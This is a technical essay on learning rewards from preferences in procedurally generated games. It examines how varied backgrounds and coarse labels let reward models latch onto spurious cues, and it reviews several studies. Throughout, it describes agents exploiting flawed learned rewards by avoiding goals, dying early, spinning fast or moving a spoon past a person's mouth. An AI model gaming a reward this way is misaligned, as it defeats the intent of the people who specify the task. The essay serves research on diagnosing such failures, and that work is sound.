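Both teams blacked out the score on the screen, because a network could have inferred the reward from it. The background was less of a concern. Breakout looks the same at the start of every game, so its background can't explain why one game ranks above another. Christiano and colleagues also taught an agent to keep level with other cars in Enduro, a racing game with changing scenery, and report that it "gets confused by changes in background". They don't establish whether the reward model or the policy caused this.

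### Why style cancels within a level but not between levels

In Procgen, two clips usually come from different levels with different artwork. The following calculation is a simplified illustration of what this could do to a reward model, not an experimental finding. Suppose the model's output is the sum of two parts:

r(o) = f(task) + g(style)

Here f depends on what is happening in the game, such as the player touching a coin, and g depends only on the artwork, which stays the same throughout a level. Take clip A from level 1 and clip B from level 2, each T frames long, and write F_A and F_B for the sums of f over the clips. The difference that determines the predicted preference is then:

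R_A − R_B = (F_A − F_B) + T(g₁ − g₂)

If both clips come from the same level, g₁ equals g₂ and the style term disappears, so the model can fit the judgement only through what happened in the game. If the clips come from different levels, the style term remains and is multiplied by T. With clips of 50 frames, a style difference of 0.1 per frame adds 5 to the gap between the sums, which is enough to predict a preference with 99.3 per cent confidence even if the play is identical.

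The style term also grows faster early in training. Suppose a coin is visible in 5 of the 50 frames. Raising the reward for a visible coin by 0.01 changes the clip's sum by 0.05, while raising the constant for its background by 0.01 changes the sum by 0.5. Gradient descent changes each quantity in proportion to its effect on the loss, so the background's constant would grow ten times as fast. A real network has no separate parameter for each background, but any feature that is active in every frame has a similar advantage.

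### Twelve demonstrations on twelve levels

Suppose a researcher applies T-REX to CoinRun with 12 demonstrations, each on a different level with a different background. A judge ranks the demonstrations by how close the player came to the coin and how quickly it got there. The network could assign a reward of 0.1 per frame to the background of the worst demonstration, 0.2 to the next, and so on up to 1.2 for the best. These 12 constants would rank all 66 pairs correctly without the network having to detect the coin.

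The constants would fit the snippets better than the true reward does. Most snippets contain no coin. When neither snippet in a pair contains one, the true reward sums to zero for both, which gives a predicted probability of 50 per cent and a loss of 0.69. With snippets of 50 frames, the constants predict every label with at least 99.3 per cent confidence, so the loss is never above 0.007.

To detect the problem, the researcher would have to hold out whole levels, because held-out snippets from the same 12 demonstrations have the same backgrounds and ranks as the training snippets. The generator sets backgrounds regardless of how well anyone will play, so on new levels the constants are unrelated to return. Given two snippets of equal length from new levels, the model would rank the better one higher about half the time.

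If every combination of artwork is equally likely, at least two of twelve random CoinRun levels would usually share a background, but all twelve would have different full combinations about 99 per cent of the time.

### What an agent learns from a constant reward

A reward that is constant within a level gives the agent no information about which way to move, but it affects how long the agent should keep playing. The table shows the discounted return in CoinRun for a constant reward of 0.1 or −0.1 per step, with γ = 0.999.

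| What the agent does | Steps | Return at +0.1 per step | Return at −0.1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survives until the time limit | 1,000 | 63.2 | −63.2 |
| Takes the coin | 128 | 12.0 | −12.0 |
| Dies early | 20 | 2.0 | −2.0 |

With the positive constant, the agent does best by avoiding the coin, because taking it ends the episode. With the negative constant, it does best by dying as soon as possible. This would hold even if the model also gave the correct 10 points for the coin, or 8.8 after discounting. Taking the coin would then return 20.8 with the positive constant, which is less than surviving returns, and −3.2 with the negative constant, which is less than dying returns.

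How the rewards are processed determines which of these errors to expect. Shifting the rewards to average zero, as Christiano and colleagues did, would make the constant positive on some backgrounds and negative on others. Brown and colleagues instead passed the model's output through a function that gives a number between 0 and 1, so a constant reward would always favour longer episodes. This does little harm in many Atari games, because surviving longer usually means scoring more. In Pong, though, their learned reward favoured long games without a clear win or loss.

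Experiments with another kind of learned reward have confirmed that its sign can have this effect. In adversarial imitation learning, a classifier is trained to distinguish an expert's play from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for play classified as the expert's. In an example from *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018), the expert moves from one position to a second and then to the goal, earning learned rewards of about 0.3 and 0.48. An agent that steps back once and repeats the first move before going to the goal collects the 0.3 twice. With γ = 0.99, its return is about 1.06, compared with 0.77 for the expert.

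*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) measured the effect in small grid worlds. With only positive rewards, agents always ran to the time limit and failed to learn the task. Negative rewards worked well when finishing the task was the only way to end an episode, but led to short episodes and a lower success rate when there were other ways to end it. CoinRun is one of these harder cases, because an episode ends when the agent either reaches the coin or dies.

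Christiano and colleagues avoided part of the problem by hiding the ends of episodes from the agent, so play became one continuous stream. They did this mainly because the ending can reveal information about the task. In Procgen, it would also remove the agent's incentive to end a level early or delay its end. But the next level would bring a new background and possibly a new constant, so an agent could still gain by staying on a level with a high constant.

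### Rare rewards, small objects and coarse labels

Preference learning would be difficult in Procgen even without a style term, partly because rewards are rare. A CoinRun episode of 128 steps has 104 possible clips of 25 steps, the length used for Atari, and only the last contains the reward for the coin. If a program compares two random clips from successful episodes by their true reward, they will tie about 98 per cent of the time. Christiano and colleagues found that ties still help a reward model as long as they are not too common, and ties never made up a large majority in their Atari games.

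T-REX avoids most ties by giving each snippet the rank of its whole game, but this makes some labels wrong. A snippet in which a good player waits for an enemy to pass can rank above one in which a poor player scores. The 6,000 labels also contain much less information than 6,000 independent labels would, because they all derive from one ordering of 12 games, which takes less than 29 bits to specify.

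The object that determines the label is often tiny too. In a maze 25 cells wide, the cheese covers at most about 7 of the image's 4,096 pixels, while the walls and floor fill most of the rest. The label applies to the whole snippet, so the network has to learn that those few pixels, in a few of the frames, are what matter.

Good players also avoid some events the model needs to learn about. In FruitBot, touching an egg loses points, but a trained agent steers round eggs. Makiievskyi, Zhou and Chiswick suggest in *Assessing Generalization in Reward Learning* that a model trained on such play may learn that fruit is good but treat everything else as neutral. Games by weaker players add more collisions, but a snippet of their play may include both fruit and eggs under a single low rank.

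### Accurate comparisons, bad agents

In *A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) investigated how often such shortcuts lead to bad behaviour. In causal confusion, a model relies on a feature that accompanies the preferred behaviour but is not the reason for the preference. The reward itself is then wrong, whereas the agents that ignored a moved coin had a correct one.

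The team used three simulated robot tasks: moving an arm to a target (Reacher), feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch. They produced demonstrations of varying quality by making a trained robot act at random between 0 and 100 per cent of the time, and used the true reward to generate preferences between pairs of demonstrations. They trained reward models on all pairs from 40, 120 or 324 demonstrations, and tested them on 1,770 pairs from 60 others. They then trained new agents on each learned reward for a million steps.

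| Task | Training pairs | Test pairs ranked correctly (%) | Success with learned reward (%) | Success with true reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 780 | 93.9 | 4.0 | 82.7 |
| Reacher | 7,140 | 96.2 | 5.3 | 82.7 |
| Reacher | 52,326 | 96.6 | 10.0 | 82.7 |
| Feeding | 780 | 89.1 | 5.7 | 99.0 |
| Feeding | 7,140 | 96.0 | 43.7 | 99.0 |
| Feeding | 52,326 | 97.6 | 60.3 | 99.0 |
| Itch scratching | 780 | 86.9 | 0.0 | 97.0 |
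| Itch scratching | 7,140 | 91.8 | 0.3 | 97.0 |
| Itch scratching | 52,326 | 92.8 | 1.3 | 97.0 |

The learned rewards ranked new demonstrations well, but the agents trained on them mostly failed. In every row, the unsuccessful agent scored higher on the learned reward than the agent trained on the true reward, so the failures were not caused by training failing to maximise the learned reward.

In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun much faster than in any demonstration. Fast movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the demonstrations, so the reward model had given speed a small positive weight. In the feeding task, the model had learned to reward reducing the signed distance between spoon and mouth, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

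Tien and colleagues then found that performance in Reacher fell almost linearly as they added inputs unrelated to the reward. In the feeding task, hiding information about the food from the reward model cut success from 97 to 4 per cent. An agent trained on the true reward reached 99 per cent without that information, so the remaining inputs were enough for choosing actions but not for inferring the reward. Errors in the preferences also made the agents worse, even when the reward model's test accuracy stayed high.

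Tien and colleagues tried to correct such mistakes by collecting new comparisons during training, so that the agent's odd behaviour would appear in the data. The problem remained after 50 rounds, each with ten new demonstrations. But in HalfCheetah, a running task whose reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the two larger training sets produced roughly correct rewards.

The robot results show that a high score on held-out comparisons is weak evidence of a good reward. A Procgen reward model that relied on backgrounds could look just as accurate if it were tested only on familiar levels. The results don't show that artwork misleads a reward model, because the robots' reward models received lists of measurements instead of images.

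### When the background gives away the answer

In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) tested how background colour affects reward models. A simulated robot pushed a puck to a goal, along a clear path in one task and around a wall in the other. In the first task, every preferred recording had a blue background and every rejected one had a grey background. In the second, the colours were reversed. The team then swapped the colours within each task and measured how often the reward models still picked the better recording.

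| Training | Clear path, colours swapped (%) | Wall, colours swapped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry loss, one task | 23.3 | 11.3 |
| Bradley-Terry loss, both tasks | 36.7 | 22.7 |
| Both tasks, with reasons for each preference | 79.3 | 90.0 |

The first two rows are below 50 per cent because the swap reversed the connection between colour and quality. A model that relied only on colour would score 0, and one that ignored colour could score close to 100. On the wall task, the ordinary model chose the worse recording in almost nine pairs out of ten, so the background usually influenced its choice more than the play did.

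The experiment shows that the style term can dominate a real network, but its false cue was as strong as possible. Procgen chooses backgrounds independently of how well the agent plays, so any correlation between the two in the training set arises by chance and weakens with more demonstrations. On new levels the correlation is absent rather than reversed, so a model that depended on it would score about 50 per cent.

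*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) gives a language example of that milder case. The task was to find the odd one out among five foods. The four matching items came from the same category, such as fruit, in every training example, so a model could succeed by choosing whatever was not a fruit. This rule fails on four vegetables and a dessert, because none of them is a fruit. On new categories, the ordinary reward model often scored about 20 per cent, the same as guessing.

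The last row of the table above is for Hwang and colleagues' method, which pairs each preference with a short reason, such as "pushes puck closer to goal". A language model turns the reason into a direction in the reward model's internal space. Training then encourages the reward model to predict the preference from differences along that direction rather than from the rest of the recording. In these experiments, a program with access to the true reward generated the reasons, and a person's reasons could be less reliable.

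### When more visual variety should help

Varied artwork can mislead a reward model when each style appears in only one or two demonstrations, because the model can learn a fixed score for each background instead of judging the play. If the same background appears with both good and bad play, a single score can't fit all the labels. If n demonstrations use k different backgrounds, and background is unrelated to return, one score per background will explain, on average, (k − 1)/(n − 1) of the variation in return. With 12 demonstrations and 12 backgrounds, that is all of it. With CoinRun's 34 backgrounds, it is about a third for 100 demonstrations and 3 per cent for 1,000.

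This protection is weaker if the network can recognise whole combinations of artwork. A set of 1,000 CoinRun levels would have about 950 different combinations, enough to explain about 95 per cent of the variation. A network might not memorise that many, but adding more kinds of artwork keeps memorisation possible as the set grows, so it is safer to add demonstrations without adding artwork.

Researchers can also reuse a seed and compare several attempts at the same level. Four attempts on each of three levels still give 12 demonstrations, but 18 of the 66 pairs now come from within a level, where the style term cancels. Because these pairs provide no evidence about g, the network could still give each level an arbitrary constant that rewards longer or shorter episodes. To push those constants towards zero, the training set also needs pairs from different levels in which neither style consistently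 belongs to the preferred attempt.

Hwang and colleagues tested this kind of variety. A robot had to handle the larger of two cubes, and the reward model learned from images. The larger cube was always red in two of the tasks and always blue in the other two. The table shows accuracy with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss after the team swapped the colours.

| Task | Trained on that task only (%) | Trained on all four tasks (%) |
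|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 16.7 | 53.3 |
| Push | 61.0 | 86.7 |
| Place | 46.0 | 83.3 |
| Pull | 5.3 | 58.7 |

Training on all four tasks also meant four times as many comparisons, but the extra comparisons alone probably don't explain the improvement. For a model trained on two tasks with numerical inputs, ten times as many comparisons raised accuracy on swapped colours only from 57 to 69 per cent for picking up and from 67 to 77 per cent for placing. The model also received a description of the task, which may have caused the remaining errors by letting it learn to favour red for one task and blue for the other.

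## Tests of learned reward models on Procgen levels

Only one project seems to have trained reward models on preferences between Procgen recordings and tested them on unseen levels. Makiievskyi and colleagues did the work in 2020 at AI Safety Camp, an annual programme in which early-career researchers collaborate on a project. Their report is an unfinished draft that describes the results in words, without figures, and they don't seem to have published a final version. They mention a second reward-learning method in their code repository but give no results there for either method.

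### The AI Safety Camp experiment

The team chose CoinRun, FruitBot, StarPilot and BigFish because these games differ in gameplay and rewards. For each game, they trained PPO agents and saved copies at different stages of training. They then recorded 2,000 demonstrations, each on a different level, using a randomly chosen saved agent for each so that the play ranged from poor to good. They used 1,500 demonstrations for training and kept the other 500 for testing.

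The team trained the reward models with T-REX, which cuts ranked demonstrations into snippets. They used sets of 9, 12, 15, 20, 50, 100, 200, 500 or 1,000 demonstrations, with five runs for each size. They expected the smallest sets to cause overfitting and the larger ones to give better rewards.

The tests measured pairwise accuracy, which is how often a reward model gave the higher total reward to the snippet from the better demonstration, and the correlation between predicted and true reward. Accuracy was decent, but the correlations were erratic and sometimes strongly negative. In exploratory tests, new agents trained on the learned rewards played very badly.

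Accuracy and correlation can disagree because episodes vary in length, while snippets are all the same length. Suppose a reward model gives 0.5 per step to a player who takes the coin in 60 steps, and 0.1 per step to one who wanders until the limit of 1,000 steps. Over snippets of 50 steps, the totals are 25 and 5, so the model correctly ranks the first player higher. Over whole episodes, the totals are 30 and 100, and the ranking is reversed. Makiievskyi and colleagues don't say whether they calculated the correlations over whole episodes, so this is only a possible explanation.

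The team briefly replaced each predicted reward with its absolute value. This helped with the negative correlations, but they dropped it because they had no good justification for it. They also spent several days trying to use EPIC with their reward models but could not get it to work. EPIC measures the distance between two reward functions, ignoring differences that do not affect which policy is best.

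### Why predicted reward rose with time

The team plotted the predicted rewards and found that they were negative at the start of an episode and higher later. A rule that gave more reward to later steps could explain most of what the models had learned. The team could not tell how a model identified late steps on new levels, but suspected that it used the backgrounds, since Procgen has a fixed number of them. They planned to remove the backgrounds but report no results from doing so.

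Backgrounds could explain only part of the pattern. A level keeps the same background throughout, so recognising it does not show how much of the episode has passed. The background would help only if the visible part of it changed as the player moved. Other features also show progress. In BigFish the player grows during the episode, and in CoinRun the coin and the final wall come into view only near the end.

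T-REX itself could also have produced the pattern, because in their Atari experiments Brown and colleagues never started the better game's snippet earlier than the worse game's. A reward that rose steadily with time would therefore rank every training pair correctly unless both snippets started at the same time. If the games are equally long and the start times are otherwise random, the worse game's snippet starts halfway through on average, and the better game's starts three quarters of the way through.

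Makiievskyi and colleagues do not say whether their version of T-REX kept this rule. If it did, and they also used the rule to choose test snippets, a model that detected only how much time had passed in the episode would have appeared accurate.

The team came to suspect that T-REX's Atari agents had learned little more than to survive longer. But Brown and colleagues also trained T-REX agents that outperformed their demonstrations in the running task HalfCheetah, where every recording had 1,000 steps. T-REX can therefore learn more than survival, at least when it is given measurements of a robot's movements instead of images.

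### Better labels and FruitBot's penalties

In another test, the team ranked snippets by the true reward earned in each one instead of by the rank of the whole demonstration it came from. This gave much better results in several games, although a real application would not have these labels.

The artwork stayed the same in this test, so varied backgrounds do not make reward learning impossible, though they could still have been a cause of the earlier failures. With the new labels, one snippet from a level can rank high and another low, so a model can no longer fit the labels by giving each level's background a fixed score. The new labels also weaken the link between time and rank, and they correct snippets that had the wrong label. Any of these changes could have caused the improvement.

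In FruitBot, the predicted total reward rose correctly when the player collected fruit, but it still did not fall when the player hit something else. Good players rarely hit such objects, but the team doubted that this was the cause because the training set already included many weak demonstrations with negative rewards. Adding more weak demonstrations did not help in preliminary tests, and the team could not rule out a programming error.

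They also started testing fixed sequences of levels, which would make Procgen more like Atari, but had no solid results when they wrote the report.

### Other learned rewards on Procgen

Some evidence comes from imitation learning, in which an agent learns from an expert's play. In *An Empirical Investigation of Representation Learning for Imitation*, Chen, Toyer and colleagues (2022) tested two methods on easy levels of four games. Behavioural cloning trains a network to choose the expert's action for each image, without learning a reward. Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning (GAIL) gets its reward from a classifier trained to recognise the expert's play.

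The table shows mean returns on unseen levels, next to the scores of OpenAI's blind agent. "Altered" means training included image augmentation, which GAIL used only for the classifier.

| Game | Blind agent | Cloning, ordinary images | Cloning, altered images | GAIL, altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 5 | 6.5 | 6.7 | 3.4 |
| FruitBot | −1.5 | 2.2 | 13.7 | −2.4 |
| Jumper | 3 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
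| Miner | 1.5 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 0.7 |

GAIL scored below the blind agent in three of the four games. It did about as badly on its training levels, so the agents had failed to learn the games in the first place. GAIL also failed in most of Brown and colleagues' Atari games, where the artwork hardly changes, so visual variety may not explain its poor scores. Chen and colleagues say that GAIL's classifier does not generally become a valid reward for the task.

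*CoinRun* reports a better result for rewards learned from images. Its ACE agent first learned which images came with reward on levels where the coin was at the end. It then recorded the first 50 steps of play on 50 unrewarded levels with the coin elsewhere. From both sets of images, the algorithm produced two possible reward functions. One in effect rewarded reaching the right-hand end of the level, and the other rewarded getting the coin.

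A person can choose between the two functions by looking at one typical high-scoring image for each. After 100,000 steps of training on the coin function, the agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of 50,000 new levels, compared with 59.13 per cent for the standard agent. An agent trained on the average of both functions, without any human choice, reached 65.42 per cent.

These agents learned from a reward model that worked on images from varied levels, but the model started from true rewards for single moments, which are much more informative than comparisons between clips. The ACE algorithm is proprietary, so other researchers can't easily check the result. The reward predictor in *Imagined Autocurricula* also learns from true rewards.

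Researchers have recently begun using vision-language models, which process both images and text, to judge play, but none of this work seems to have used Procgen. *Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on five simulated robot tasks. Its model scores each image in a clip by its similarity to a written description such as "open the door", then labels the clip with the higher total as preferred. A reward model then learns from these preferences.

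The method compares each preference with the reward model's prediction. It keeps the label if the two roughly agree, reverses it if they disagree strongly, and sends some of the cases in between to a person. Robots trained this way did at least as well as those trained with earlier methods, with about half as many human labels.

Visual style could cause a new problem for such a judge in Procgen, because the similarity score depends on the whole image. A background that happens to resemble the description could raise the score of every frame in a level, and comparisons between levels would then contain wrong labels. Ghosh and colleagues found that the scores were noisy even for a perfect recording of a robot opening a door. They blame this kind of noise on differences between the model's training images and those from the task.

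### Keeping demonstrations and play on the same levels

Of the possible remedies, comparing play from the same levels has the best experimental support, though the experiments used other games. In *Demonstration-Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments*, Sestini, Kuhnle and Bagdanov (2020) used a relative of GAIL whose classifier contains a reward function that researchers can reuse.

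A classifier trained to recognise an expert's recordings can rely on which level is shown instead of how the expert plays. Suppose each level has between 1 and 10 objects and between 1 and 6 enemies, and the expert plays only three levels. The classifier can count the objects and enemies to check whether a recording comes from one of those three levels.

To prevent this, Sestini and colleagues made the agent play the same small set of levels as the expert while the reward was being learned. They then used the reward to train a new agent on all levels. In MiniGrid, a game where the agent must find a goal by moving through two or three rooms, 40 levels with one demonstration each were enough for nearly expert play. When the agent played random levels while the reward was being learned, 100 demonstrations were too few, and it needed about 1,000.

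They found the same pattern in three tasks from DeepCrawl, a dungeon game. With matching levels, 10 or 20 demonstrations were enough. With random levels, 100 were too few in all three tasks, and 1,000 were too few in one.

The set of levels can also be too small. In MiniGrid, a reward learned on 30 levels worked on those levels but not on new ones. Sestini and colleagues had no way to work out the right number of levels in advance.

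In these games, the network received a grid of symbols instead of a picture, so it recognised levels by their contents rather than their artwork. The method also used demonstrations instead of preferences. The results still support the cancellation argument for same-level comparisons.

### Backgrounds, augmentation and pretrained networks

No published Procgen experiment seems to have compared reward models trained with and without backgrounds, but Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) removed a misleading cue in an Atari experiment. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, they trained networks to predict the true reward from the screen, then blurred different parts of the image to find out which ones affected the prediction.

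The network's reward predictions depended most on the ball in Breakout and on the score display in Seaquest. Seaquest's score changes in the same frame as the reward, so the network could predict the reward by detecting that change. Breakout's score changes one frame later, so it couldn't help predict the reward. When Michaud and colleagues removed the score, the predictions stayed the same in Breakout but became very noisy in Seaquest.

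A similar test in Procgen would change only the background of a recorded frame, so any change in predicted reward would be an error. But the error may not matter much, since in Seaquest, a new agent trained on the noisy reward did roughly as well as one trained on the true reward.

There is only indirect evidence that image augmentation helps learned reward models. It raised the return of agents that Chen and colleagues trained by behavioural cloning from 2.2 to 13.7 in FruitBot, but made little difference in CoinRun. Those networks chose actions and did not predict reward. Augmenting the images for GAIL's classifier raised the score from 0 to 868 in a simulated task of spinning an object, so augmentation can be essential for a network that scores behaviour. However, that task has no varied levels, and GAIL still failed in Procgen with the same change.

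Another approach is to build the reward model on a network already trained on the game. Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) did this for *Bleeding Edge*, a 3D console game, in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*. They trained an agent to imitate 9,875 hours of human play, then used its internal features in a reward model that learned which of three launch pads the agent should go to.

A program generated the preferences based on which pad the agent reached and how long it took. The reward model was more accurate than one built on random features at every dataset size tested, from 50 comparisons to about 500,000. When trained on about 100 comparisons, it ranked more than 90 per cent of test pairs correctly.

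Jelley and colleagues used a single map and a single character, so their test did not include changes in visual style. In Procgen, features from an agent trained on few levels could even make the problem worse, because such features often encode which level the agent is in. An agent trained on thousands of levels would be a safer starting point.

Pretraining on images alone has a similar risk. Chen and colleagues trained a network to recognise altered copies of the same CoinRun frame, and found that it responded mainly to the background. The boundary between background and terrain shifts quickly as the player moves, which makes it useful for telling frames apart. Representing obstacles was less useful for this task. This makes it more plausible that a reward model could use the background to track progress through a level, as the camp team suspected.

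### Retraining an agent from scratch

A learned reward model may seem good because the agent that trained alongside it plays well. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested the reward model separately by freezing it, training a new agent on it from scratch and measuring the new agent's true return.

In HalfCheetah, McKinney and colleagues varied how long the original agent trained while the reward model was learning, from 1 million to 8 million steps, and kept the number of comparisons the same. Longer training improved the original agent but made the new agents worse. The researchers suggest that the comparisons came mostly from skilled movement, so the reward model had learned too little about the clumsy movements of an agent early in training.

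A second test compared a single reward model with the average of five in a small world with two rooms, where the agent should stay in the inner one. Some new agents got almost no true reward with a single model, but with the average, every new agent did at least as well as the original. The single models sometimes gave high rewards by mistake to places that hardly appeared in the comparisons, and averaging reduced these errors. Both tasks are simple, and the second has no images.

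T-REX always trains a new agent on a finished reward model, so the camp team's exploratory agents were already a version of this test. But if an agent does badly, the cause could be either the reward or the agent's training. Langosco and colleagues found that CoinRun agents can learn to run past the coin even when they are trained with the correct reward.

Two checks would help separate these causes. The first is to train another agent on the true reward with the same settings. If it also fails on the test levels, the learned reward may not be the cause. The second, which Tien and colleagues used for robots, is to score both agents' play with the learned reward. If the failed agent scores higher, the learned reward is wrong. If the successful agent scores higher, the reward model can recognise better play, but the failed agent did not learn to produce it.

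### An experiment to isolate visual style

Testing whether backgrounds mislead a reward model requires changing the backgrounds while keeping the play, the labels and the images of the agent the same. Because Procgen's rules are deterministic, a researcher can record a player's actions once and replay them on the same seed with different artwork. If the rewards arrive at the same steps, the recordings differ only in appearance.

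The experiment needs a third version with the same detailed background in every level, because turning the backgrounds black also makes objects easier to see. This would require a small change to the code.

| Images given to the reward model | Background helps identify the level | Background makes objects harder to see |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backgrounds | Yes | Yes |
| One detailed background for all levels | No | Yes |
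| Black backgrounds | No | No |

If the reward model does badly only with ordinary backgrounds, it has probably been using them to identify levels. If it does badly with both kinds of detailed background, it is more likely failing to detect the objects. If it does badly in all three versions, the cause is something else, perhaps the labels.

FruitBot and BigFish would be suitable games because their returns vary enough to rank most demonstrations. All three versions should use a single theme, the same demonstrations and the same pairs of snippets. Both snippets in a pair should start at the same time step, so that time cannot predict the label. Each demonstration should come from a different level, and researchers should repeat the test with 12, 100 and 1,000 demonstrations. The harm from ordinary backgrounds would probably shrink as the number of demonstrations grows.

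The next step would be to train a new agent on each reward model. Two copies of the game can run with the same seeds and actions. The agent would receive ordinary images from one copy, and the reward model would receive its own version of the images from the other. Any difference between the agents would then come from the reward and not from the images they received.

Researchers would measure the agents' true returns on unseen levels and the reward models' accuracy on recordings from those levels. For comparison, they would train one set of agents on the true reward and another on a constant positive reward. If an agent trained on a learned reward did no better than the agents trained on the constant reward, it would probably have learned only to survive.

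Five runs of each condition in both games would require 110 agents. OpenAI estimates that 25 million steps on easy levels take about 3 GPU-hours, so training the agents would take about 330 GPU-hours. Drawing the second set of images and training the reward models would take additional time. A further comparison could replace the 100 demonstrations with four attempts on each of 25 levels, to test whether same-level pairs help in Procgen as they did in MiniGrid.
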